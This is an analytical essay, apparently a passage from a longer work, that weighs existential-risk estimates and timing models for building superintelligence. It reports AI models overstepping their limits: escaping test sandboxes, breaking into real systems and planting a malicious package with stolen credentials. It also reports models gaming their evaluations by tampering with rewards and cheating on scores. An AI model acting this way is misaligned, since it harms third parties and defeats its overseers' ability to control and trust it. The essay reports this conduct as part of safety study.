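The tournament's combined figures may be too low, because participants' separate estimates of the total risk from all causes exceed the sum of the parts. Subtracting AI risk from those totals leaves roughly 0.6 per cent for the superforecasters and 3 per cent for the experts, or about 0.008 and 0.04 per cent a year. These are only rough upper estimates, since medians can't strictly be subtracted from one another. The gap between the totals and the sum of the parts might reflect dangers that nobody asked about, or inconsistent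 answers. Either way, Ord's background hazard is between 11 and 80 times the superforecasters'.

An AI that arrived now and protected us perfectly could remove almost 9 percentage points of risk over the century by Ord's estimates, but at most 0.6 of a point by the superforecasters'. A delay that made AI only slightly safer would outweigh that smaller benefit. But the superforecasters also think AI is much less dangerous than Ord does. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so the ratio of the other risks to AI risk varies less between sources than the size of either. The ratio is about 0.9 for Ord and 1.7 for the 2008 survey. For the tournament, it ranges from 0.5 to 1 among experts and from 0.2 to 1.6 among superforecasters, depending on which of the two totals one uses.

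It is hard to say whether the superforecasters or the experts deserve more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 per cent to the results that occurred, while the experts had given 21, 25 and 44 per cent, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI, but it is little evidence about their views on plague or nuclear war. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with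 9 per cent of superforecasters.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of paid argument did not bring the two sides together. Its forecasts are the ones from 2022. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, conceded that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. The effect is probably weaker among people who work with probabilities, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

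### Old dangers and new ones

The estimates of natural risks are the most reliable, because humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for at least 2,000 centuries. If these hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The argument works less well for disease, since air travel and modern medicine have both changed the odds, and it provides little evidence about permanent collapse. Even so, nobody in the table puts all the natural risks together above 0.001 per cent a year, so protection from asteroids is no reason to hurry AI development.

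Ord's estimate for nuclear war is low for a different reason. He knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with existing arsenals would kill everyone, and no solid account of how it would end civilisation for good. His estimate therefore depends on the size of the arsenals, which he now expects to grow. Aird's database includes a much higher figure from Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster. His 2018 model puts the expected loss of humanity's long-run potential from full-scale nuclear war at 0.29 per cent a year, three times Ord's figure for all the non-AI dangers combined. The model relies on a survey with only seven responses, one of them Denkenberger's own. Anders Sandberg's adaptation of the model gives 0.051 per cent.

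Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics vary enormously. Ord's is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), also in the database, put the risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019 per cent a year, about 1/180 of Ord's rate. In *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020), Fodor argued that Ord had greatly overestimated the risks from both pandemics and AI. He put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the century at 0.0002 per cent, though he asked readers not to take the number very seriously.

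Williams reports that the tournament's participants disagreed on how hard it would be to make a pathogen both lethal and contagious enough. Many also doubted that anyone would want one, since most governments and terrorists have little use for a weapon they can't aim. Others replied that the technology will get cheaper and that a few people might want to kill indiscriminately. The experts' figure of 1 per cent comes from only seven people, some of whom the organisers found through groups that work on existential risk.

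Nanotechnology was the original reason for wanting AI first, but later estimates barely include it. The 2008 participants thought it about as dangerous as superintelligence. Ord grouped it with dystopias, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments as "other" dangers, and gave the whole group 2 per cent. Pamlin and Armstrong gave nanotechnology 0.01 per cent over a century in a 2015 report, and the tournament had no question about it.

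Ord's second large category, unforeseen technologies, has no mechanism that anyone could examine. Putting its risk at zero would be unreasonable, since nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. But Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is a judgement about how many such surprises remain, and together with his "other" category it makes up about 60 per cent of his background hazard. Someone who rejects both estimates as too speculative is left with a background hazard of roughly 0.04 per cent a year, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics.

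### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, more than 50 times their figure for extinction from nuclear war. For engineered pathogens, they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8 per cent, 80 times their extinction figure. For AI, they judged catastrophe less than 6 times as likely as extinction.

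*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that going from killing a tenth of humanity to killing nearly everyone is a much bigger step for war and disease than for AI. A nuclear war would leave people in bunkers and on remote islands, and even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors.

The argument about early AI concerns existential catastrophe, which neither of the tournament's measures quite captures. Extinction leaves out permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, so the tournament's low figures for it understate the total. Mass death overstates it, because a civilisation that loses a tenth or even half of its people may recover. The superforecasters' rate for non-AI catastrophes is about 0.08 per cent a year, close to Ord's 0.09 per cent for existential catastrophe. The two figures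 would be consistent if civilisation hardly ever recovered from such a disaster, but few historians would accept that. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed far more than a tenth of its people.

### Dangers that have not arrived yet

A constant yearly rate fits the risk from asteroids better than the risk from nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply that the risk of extinction from natural events stays at about 0.00005 per cent a year, while the risk from nuclear war rises from about 0.0001 per cent a year before 2030 to 0.0013 per cent after 2050.

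The average is even less informative for technologies that do not exist yet. Suppose that a new weapon carries a 3 per cent risk this century, but nobody can build it before 2070. Delaying AI from 2030 to 2040 would add none of that risk, because the weapon would still be decades away. Delaying it from 2065 to 2075 might add most of the 3 percentage points, if the weapon were most dangerous soon after its invention. Spreading the risk evenly over the century, at about 0.03 per cent a year, would give 0.3 of a percentage point for either delay.

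About 97 per cent of Ord's background hazard comes from new technologies, so the risk added by waiting depends mostly on what might be invented in the meantime. McAleese adds up the dangers in Ord's table that accumulate steadily over time, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, and gets only about 0.003 per cent a year. We can't tell from the total for the century alone whether the next ten years hold almost none of the risk from new technologies or a large part of it.

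### Counting the same risk twice

Estimates of pandemic risk may already include pandemics that AI would help cause. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that language models could teach more people to make dangerous pathogens. If a terrorist can build a pathogen only with such help, early AI would bring that risk sooner, not prevent it. Counting it among the background dangers makes the case for hurrying look stronger than it is. The same deaths may also be counted again under AI, since several of the tournament's teams listed biological and nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might cause extinction.

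Williams found a hint of this overlap in the forecasts. Experts thought extinction from engineered pathogens was much more likely than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons. One explanation she considers is that the experts were thinking of a pathogen released by an AI, which none of those questions covered. Another is that one group's answers were inconsistent.

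A more recent survey by the institute tried to separate the two sources of risk. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so only second-hand evidence, experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent with AI capabilities. On these figures, AI would account for four-fifths of the higher risk. The survey question was about epidemics, and AI's share of extinction risk could be quite different. But if even half of Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics depended on AI, his background hazard would fall from 0.091 to about 0.074 per cent a year.

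The estimates are also biased in the other direction, because Ord and the tournament's participants were forecasting the actual future, in which advanced AI may well arrive this century. Someone who expects a friendly superintelligence by 2060 will give a low estimate of the risk from nanotechnology in 2090, because the AI would have dealt with it. The background hazard is the risk in a world still without such an AI, which could be higher. Neither Ord nor the tournament's organisers estimated that risk separately, so it is not clear which bias is larger.

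### The silence in space

*Superintelligence 27*, from Katja Grace's reading group, reports Kenzi Amodei's argument that all these figures could be far too low. Amodei argues that the Great Filter, which is whatever keeps civilisations from visibly spreading through space, probably stops them before they build advanced AI.

The argument depends on the filter still being ahead of us, and the reason to think it is comes from counting observers. Suppose that two histories of the universe are initially equally plausible. In the first, life hardly ever starts, and one planet reaches our stage. In the second, a million planets reach our stage and almost all of them then perish. Someone who weights each history by the number of people in their position will favour the second by a million to one. That rule is controversial. One member of the group added that if we might be living in a computer simulation,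 finding ourselves at this stage is weaker evidence about how many real planets reach it.

Ord's figures support the reply that the filter lies in our past. At his rate of 0.09 per cent a year, about 40 per cent of civilisations would last a thousand years without AI, but a filter has to stop almost all of them. The silence also does not prove that no civilisation has succeeded with AI. Another member suggested that a friendly AI might choose to spread inconspicuously.

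Even if the filter lies ahead, this is a weaker reason to hurry AI than it seems. Other civilisations could have hurried too, and if that had saved them, some of them should be visible. Amodei's argument implies that AI is harder to build than people think, which would explain why we see none, but then humanity should also expect to find it hard. The argument could also favour technologies other than AI. One member of the group wanted to hurry self-replicating space robots instead, arguing that any civilisation that launched them would be visible and so would have got past the filter.

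## How long would it pay to wait?

Each year without superintelligence exposes humanity to another year of existential risk from sources other than AI, but it also gives researchers another year to make AI safer. Most published estimates put the risk from those other sources between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent a year. How long a delay would be worthwhile also depends on how fast the risk from AI would fall. A few writers have combined both quantities in models that maximise only humanity's chance of long-term survival.

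### One percentage point a year

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50 per cent risk. He assumed that each year of alignment research would lower this risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On these figures, delay lowers total existential risk unless a year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of risk from other sources.

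The state risks, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, total about 0.003 per cent a year, which is some 300 times too small to justify hurrying. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. The total over that time would be about 3 per cent. In his model, though, there would be no reason to wait more than 50 years, because the risk from AI would be gone by then.

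He was less sure about the step risks from technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which add up to about 8 per cent this century. He thought hurrying AI might lower the total risk if these risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, but that delay would lower it if they are smaller or shrinking. He thought one more year of delay might still help, but that a delay of centuries would be unwise, because each year's alignment research would eventually reduce risk by less than the chance of somebody inventing another dangerous technology that year.

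On McAleese's own figures, the case for delay is stronger than this. How much of the step risks would arrive during the delay matters more than their total size. Even if the whole 8 per cent arrived within 50 years, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 50 per cent to about 92 per cent.

That result assumes that the risk from AI falls by one percentage point a year, which is a guess. McAleese expected researchers to use up the easy ideas first, but he also expected their numbers to grow and their work to become more relevant as superintelligence came closer. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so that the risk would fall at a steady rate. But cutting the risk from 2 per cent to 1 seems likely to take longer than cutting it from 50 to 49. McAleese also pointed out that delay could make AI more dangerous if cheaper computers let small, less careful groups build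 it.

His threshold of 1 per cent is also too low, because a plague that destroys humanity next year makes no difference to the outcome if AI would have done the same. When the risk from AI is 50 per cent, the other dangers therefore reduce the chance of survival by only about half their own probability. Building AI now gives a 50 per cent chance of survival, and waiting a year gives 51 per cent multiplied by the chance of getting through that year. Waiting is better as long as the chance that another danger destroys humanity during that year is less than about 2 per cent.

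### The best date

The same comparison works for any date. Let *h* be the yearly hazard from everything other than AI, and let *p(t)* be the probability that a superintelligence built *t* years from now causes an existential catastrophe. Assume that if it goes well, it ends all the other risks. Humanity then survives if it lasts until year *t* and the AI goes well, which has the probability

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

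The first factor, the chance of lasting until year *t*, shrinks as the wait gets longer. The second grows as AI becomes safer. Differentiating gives

S′(t) = e^(−ht) × [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))]

where *p′* is the rate at which the risk from AI changes, a negative number while the risk is falling. The chance of survival stops rising when the bracket reaches zero, which happens when

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h

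The left side is the yearly percentage growth in the chance that AI goes well. While it is above *h*, waiting improves the odds, and once it has fallen to *h*, humanity should build. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this kind, in which the best date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement, meaning the growth in the chance of success, equals the background hazard. If the risk falls by a twentieth in a year, from 20 to 19 per cent, the chance of success grows from 80 to 81 per cent, or by 1.25 per cent. Bostrom's own model in that paper counts the life-years of people already alive, which changes the answer.

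Now suppose that the risk from AI falls by the same proportion every year, at a rate *g*, from a starting value *p₀*. Then −p′ equals *gp*, and the condition becomes gp = h(1 − p), or

p = h / (g + h)

This is the highest risk from AI that is worth accepting. The time it takes to get there is

t = (1/g) × ln(p₀(g + h) / h)

In an invented case, the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls at a rate of 5 per cent a year. Building at once gives an 80 per cent chance of survival. The table shows how much waiting can improve that chance.

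| Yearly hazard *h* | Best wait | AI risk at that date | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92 years | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.3% | 25 years | 5.7% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 4 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 2% | none | 20% | 80.0% |

Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI imply a hazard close to that in the 0.1 per cent row. Building immediately is best only if the hazard is above 1.25 per cent a year, nearly 14 times Ord's figure. In this example, someone who wants to build AI immediately has to believe either that the other dangers are far larger than almost anyone has estimated, or that research would reduce the risk from AI much more slowly than 5 per cent a year.

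The exact date matters less than the table suggests. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent, waiting 30 years gives a 92.7 per cent chance of survival and waiting 60 years gives 93.2 per cent, both within a percentage point of the best result. With a hazard of 1 per cent, the best wait raises the chance of survival by only a third of a percentage point compared with building at once.

A mistake about the hazard lowers the chance of survival much more. If the hazard is 1 per cent, someone who waits 46 years has a 62 per cent chance of survival instead of the 80 per cent that was possible. If it is 0.1 per cent, someone who builds after 4 years has an 83 per cent chance instead of nearly 94 per cent. Someone who thinks the two values equally likely does best to wait about 15 years.

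Faster safety research can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent and the same starting risk, the best wait is about 18 years if the risk from AI falls at 20 per cent a year, and about 79 years if it falls at 1 per cent. If it falls at a quarter of a per cent, there is no reason to wait, because the risk from other dangers accumulates faster than the risk from AI falls. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model, where fairly slow but not negligible progress justifies the longest delays.

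The other dangers also limit how long it is worth waiting, however good the research is. If they pose a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of lasting 223 years is 80 per cent, the same as if it builds AI today. A longer wait would be worse than building at once, even if it produced a perfectly safe AI. At 1 per cent a year, the limit is 22 years. If the annual risk never falls, waiting for ever means certain catastrophe, so it would eventually be better to build even a very dangerous AI than to keep waiting.

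This conclusion applies to humanity as a whole. A government might face a 1 per cent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war that most of humanity would survive. If it cared only about itself, it would accept a 16.7 per cent risk from AI in the example, although the right limit for humanity as a whole was 2 per cent.

The rule simplifies a good deal. It assumes that superintelligence arrives on a single date that somebody can choose, that success removes every other danger, and that research keeps cutting the risk at the same rate. The last assumption matters a lot. If no research could remove half of the original 20 per cent risk, the best wait at a hazard of 0.1 per cent would fall from 46 years to 35, and the AI would still carry a risk of nearly 12 per cent.

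McAleese's straight line leads to a different answer again. With his figures, any hazard below 1 per cent a year justifies waiting the full 50 years. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by 2 per cent of its current level, which is also about one point in the first year. At Ord's hazard, the best wait is then about 120 years, after which a risk of 4 per cent remains. One year's progress in alignment research would hardly distinguish these two cases.

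### Dangers that arrive on a date

A constant hazard poorly describes the risk from a weapon that nobody can build yet. The rule still works if *h* changes over time, but humanity then has to anticipate the changes. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the next 30 years, and a new weapon then raises it permanently to 2 per cent. The best date for AI in this example is year 30, just before the weapon arrives, because waiting improves the odds until then and worsens them afterwards.

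A step risk can give the opposite result. Suppose a new technology other than AI carries a one-time risk of 5 per cent, which humanity must face on a known date unless it already has an aligned superintelligence. If that date is more than about 14 years away, humanity should build AI just before it. If the date is sooner, AI would still be so dangerous that humanity does better to face the other technology without it and to wait a total of 46 years before building AI.

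This answers McAleese's question about step risks more precisely. Building AI before a dangerous technology arrives is worthwhile if that technology is far enough away for most of the safety work to be done first. It is not worth rushing an unsafe AI to beat a moderate danger that is only a few years away. Nobody knows when the other technology will arrive, so a developer who aims to finish just before it could easily be late.

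### Growth and the time of perils

The timing models take the hazard as given. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell instead ask how economic growth and technological progress in general affect it. If faster progress made the world safe sooner, that might be a reason to want advanced AI early, since AI could speed up all kinds of research.

Aschenbrenner began this work alone, in a 2020 paper. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would increase risk at first but improve the chance of survival in the long run, while even a short period of stagnation could do great harm. He also allowed that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to prevent if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

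In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). They rewrite this sum over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level *A*, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Because the speed is in the denominator, moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk there. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 per cent a year for the next 50 years of progress at the normal speed, and zero afterwards. Humanity's chance of survival is 90.5 per cent at the normal speed and 95.1 per cent at double speed. If progress stops, humanity stays in the dangerous stretch, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 13.5 per cent.

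Going back to an earlier stage of development would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

Speed has this benefit only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise *X* is infinite, and humanity is doomed if it continues at the original speed. A temporary acceleration would then make no difference, though a permanent one might make survival possible. The simple model doesn't explain why the hazard would fall this way, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an explanation based on how much people are willing to spend on safety.

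In their second model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. New technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot to them. Later they have plenty to consume and more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The hazard rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

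In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if two conditions hold. First, safety spending must be effective enough that the hazard would fall if society kept its consumption constant and spent all additional output on safety. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number γ, which must be above 1. The usual estimates are above 1, but they come from ordinary economic behaviour, not from choices about existential risk.

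Even a planner who heavily discounts the distant future will eventually spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. Faster growth also helps before it has made anyone richer, because people have more reason to protect a future they expect to be better.

In the model's illustrative example, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks at just under 0.2 per cent in about 25 years. These hazards give about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Some of the numbers were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the example isn't a forecast. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology at once would avoid ten years of hazard and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

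That gain is small compared with how much a ten-year delay might reduce the risk from AI. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at 5 per cent a year, the delay would lower it by almost 8 percentage points. The two examples rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that a general benefit from faster growth would not justify building AI before it was reasonably safe.

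The argument also requires technologies to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the product of a level of technology that makes the world more dangerous and an index of protective policies and tools that improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology alone can then raise cumulative risk from a finite amount to an infinite one, leaving no chance of survival. Building AI early while alignment research continues at its old pace would be unbalanced in the same way.

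Their main result applies to state risks, but advanced AI is mostly a step risk. For step risks, going faster lowers cumulative risk if doubling the pace of progress less than doubles the yearly hazard, and raises it if the hazard more than doubles.

Speed is more likely to help when policy is good. When several risky developments happen at once, a single safety measure may reduce the danger from all of them. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, helps protect against the risks from every biology laboratory, however many there are. But this advantage doesn't apply to every measure, since each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates it.

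In the summary of a newer version (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stopping progress is perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves humanity exposed to it. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the work, objects that if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, it may be better to stay at today's level than to go through the peak. This cannot be right over an unlimited time, since any constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe, but catastrophe could be a very long time away. At a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, humanity would have a better than 65 per cent chance of lasting 4,000 years. Anyone who doubts that risk will fall after the peak could reasonably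 prefer to wait, especially if people could use the time to find a safer way through.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy strikes the best balance between safety and consumption, by the planner's own standards. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that real governments fall far short of this, and concede that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. They also say that their argument doesn't count against strict regulation of dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing that regulation sooner. Someone who defends early AI but opposes regulating it can't rely on this part of the model.

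### Danger during the wait

McAleese and Binder assume in their models that humanity incurs all the risk from AI on the day it builds a superintelligence. This was a reasonable simplification in 2021 and 2022, but it leaves out the danger from powerful systems already in use while people wait to build the next one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI laboratory for which each month of operating a system carries some chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI, as does each step to a more capable system. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which by itself increases the total danger. A pause avoids new steps while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous. Extra time makes humanity safer only if researchers use it to learn enough.

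Existential risk from AI systems already in use can greatly shorten the best wait. Suppose that risk were 0.5 per cent a year, and that an aligned superintelligence would end it along with the other risks. Adding it to a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would reduce the best wait in the earlier example from 46 years to about 12. But safety research might also make the existing systems safer, and the best wait would then be longer.

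Gan's own scenario starts with an AI that can do all the work of a software engineer and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The question in the scenario is whether a regulator can promise both to keep the risk at about 1 per cent a month or less and to delay development by no more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Without any protection, the final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months, and the whole task at least 17 months. Development may take 30 months in total.

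Gan finds that the laboratory can save time by studying safety first and then building the stronger systems. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for customers or more safety research. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from the laboratory's services over five years.

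Gan's deadline concerns a rival, not plague or nanotechnology, and the model doesn't include the rival's decisions or the risk from the rival's AI. A longer delay might be right if the rival agreed to wait too. Both promises also depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has yet measured. If it provides less than 57 per cent of what Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

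## Does extra time make AI safer?

The timing models take as given how much AI's risk falls each year. The case for building AI early is stronger if that risk falls more slowly.

### What people could do with the time

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Extra years would let the same researchers pursue more of those directions.

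Developers also need time to improve their safety tests. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a later assessment, Anthropic counts four such incidents and admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. It has since added one. Anthropic supports slower development, partly because safety research needs the time.

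Institutions also change slowly. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards should check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it as it works. Anthropic asked for these basic precautions only after the accidents.

### Agar's expected solution

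In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) argues that delay is unnecessary even though nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. He is replying to Bostrom, who had urged humanity to solve this "control problem" before building human-level AI.

Agar separates unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to be solved from those they cannot. In 2016 no electric car could travel 600 kilometres on one charge, but drivers could expect one that would, because battery designers only had to continue what they were doing. Nobody could expect to see a live Tyrannosaurus, because that would require time travel, and no existing technology was leading towards it. He thinks the control problem resembles the battery problem and that its solution will come from progress in AI, so delaying AI would also delay the solution.

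Agar expects machines to learn to act in the world gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. He thinks the first AI systems that act on their own will be clumsy, so their makers will notice bad goals and correct them before the systems can do much harm. He also expects many AI systems to develop side by side and restrain any that turn hostile.

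But even a solution that is certain to arrive may arrive too late. A driver who sets out on a 600-kilometre journey before the battery for it exists will be stranded. Similarly, a developer who builds a superintelligence too soon may not get a second attempt. Agar's argument assumes that the clumsy stage will last long enough for developers to make the corrections.

Events in 2026 partly support him. Developers caught bad behaviour in systems well short of superintelligence, and later systems behaved better. When Anthropic recreated its worst incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But Mythos 5 had acted skilfully in the original incident. It found a disposable email service, registered an account on a public software repository and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems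 installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Agar also treats AI progress as a single thing that people must either continue or delay. But developers could hold back larger systems while they keep studying the ones they have. This would delay the solution only if it required the larger systems.

### Near-final systems

Many safety researchers think that some of their work has to wait until there are AI systems close to the dangerous ones. In 2003, for example, nobody could have studied how a language model's reasoning leads it to attack. If the most useful research needs such systems, researchers could achieve less in a decade without them than in a year with them.

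One of Anthropic's experiments shows what researchers can learn from a capable model. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment required a capable model and flawed environments that had accumulated through real development.

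Calendar time therefore has to be distinguished from time spent with near-final systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI's risk is 20 per cent and that each year of research cuts the remaining risk by 2 per cent without near-final systems and by 20 per cent with them. Ten years without them would leave a risk of 16.3 per cent, while two years with them would leave 12.8 per cent. Adding a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would bring the total risk to 17.2 per cent for the ten-year wait and 13.0 per cent for the two-year one.

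This favours approaching the dangerous systems and then spending time with them before going further. It partly supports the case for early AI, because work would start soon, but it requires a long pause before the final step. Keeping near-final systems is also dangerous, and if it added a risk of more than about 2.5 per cent a year, the ten-year wait would be safer. Withholding a model from the public does not remove this risk, since Anthropic's four incidents happened in evaluations.

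### Automated safety research

How close a system has to be is partly an empirical question. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on this and on whether AI could do the research itself. In its experiments, AI agents worked on ten known faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, obedience to disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

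For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score on three to five public tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the trained model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

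Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Some safety work on weaker systems therefore transfers to stronger ones, although the step to superintelligence would be much larger than a factor of 4.7 in model size.

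Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

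In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Cheap automated research could do years of human work in weeks. That weakens the case for waiting long to build such agents, and strengthens the case for using them at length before building anything stronger. But every fault in the study already had a test, and an agent cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because serious faults may show up only in tasks that last for days.

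Of 1,601 proposed methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by submitting the same model again in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry more about mistakes that look honest. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them could be weak evidence that they are right. Developers could then finish a pause with a lot of safety research and too much confidence in it.

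### Unused computing power

Chip factories keep running during a pause in training. If developers build no larger systems for two years while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, as it does in Gan's model, they will have 16 times as much at the end. They could then jump directly to a system that would otherwise have been several steps away. Writers on AI call this unused capacity an overhang. Bostrom has a similar worry, that plentiful hardware would make the rise to superintelligence more abrupt.

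In the worst case, the pause doesn't delay the powerful system at all, and researchers lose the chance to study the weaker systems that would have come before it. Whether that happens depends on how much developers need to learn from each system to build the next. If they need to learn a lot, they can't fully catch up after the pause, so the powerful system does arrive later.

Developers could also go from 1 to 16 in four steps instead of one jump, and test the system after each step. Whoever enforced the pause could enforce these steps too, though rivals in a hurry would resent both. A pause that covered chip production would leave a much smaller overhang.

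The objection barely applies to short pauses, because at Gan's rate the available computing power grows by only about 5 per cent in two weeks. It is much stronger against a ban on training that lasts for years while chips and methods keep improving.

### Losing the lead

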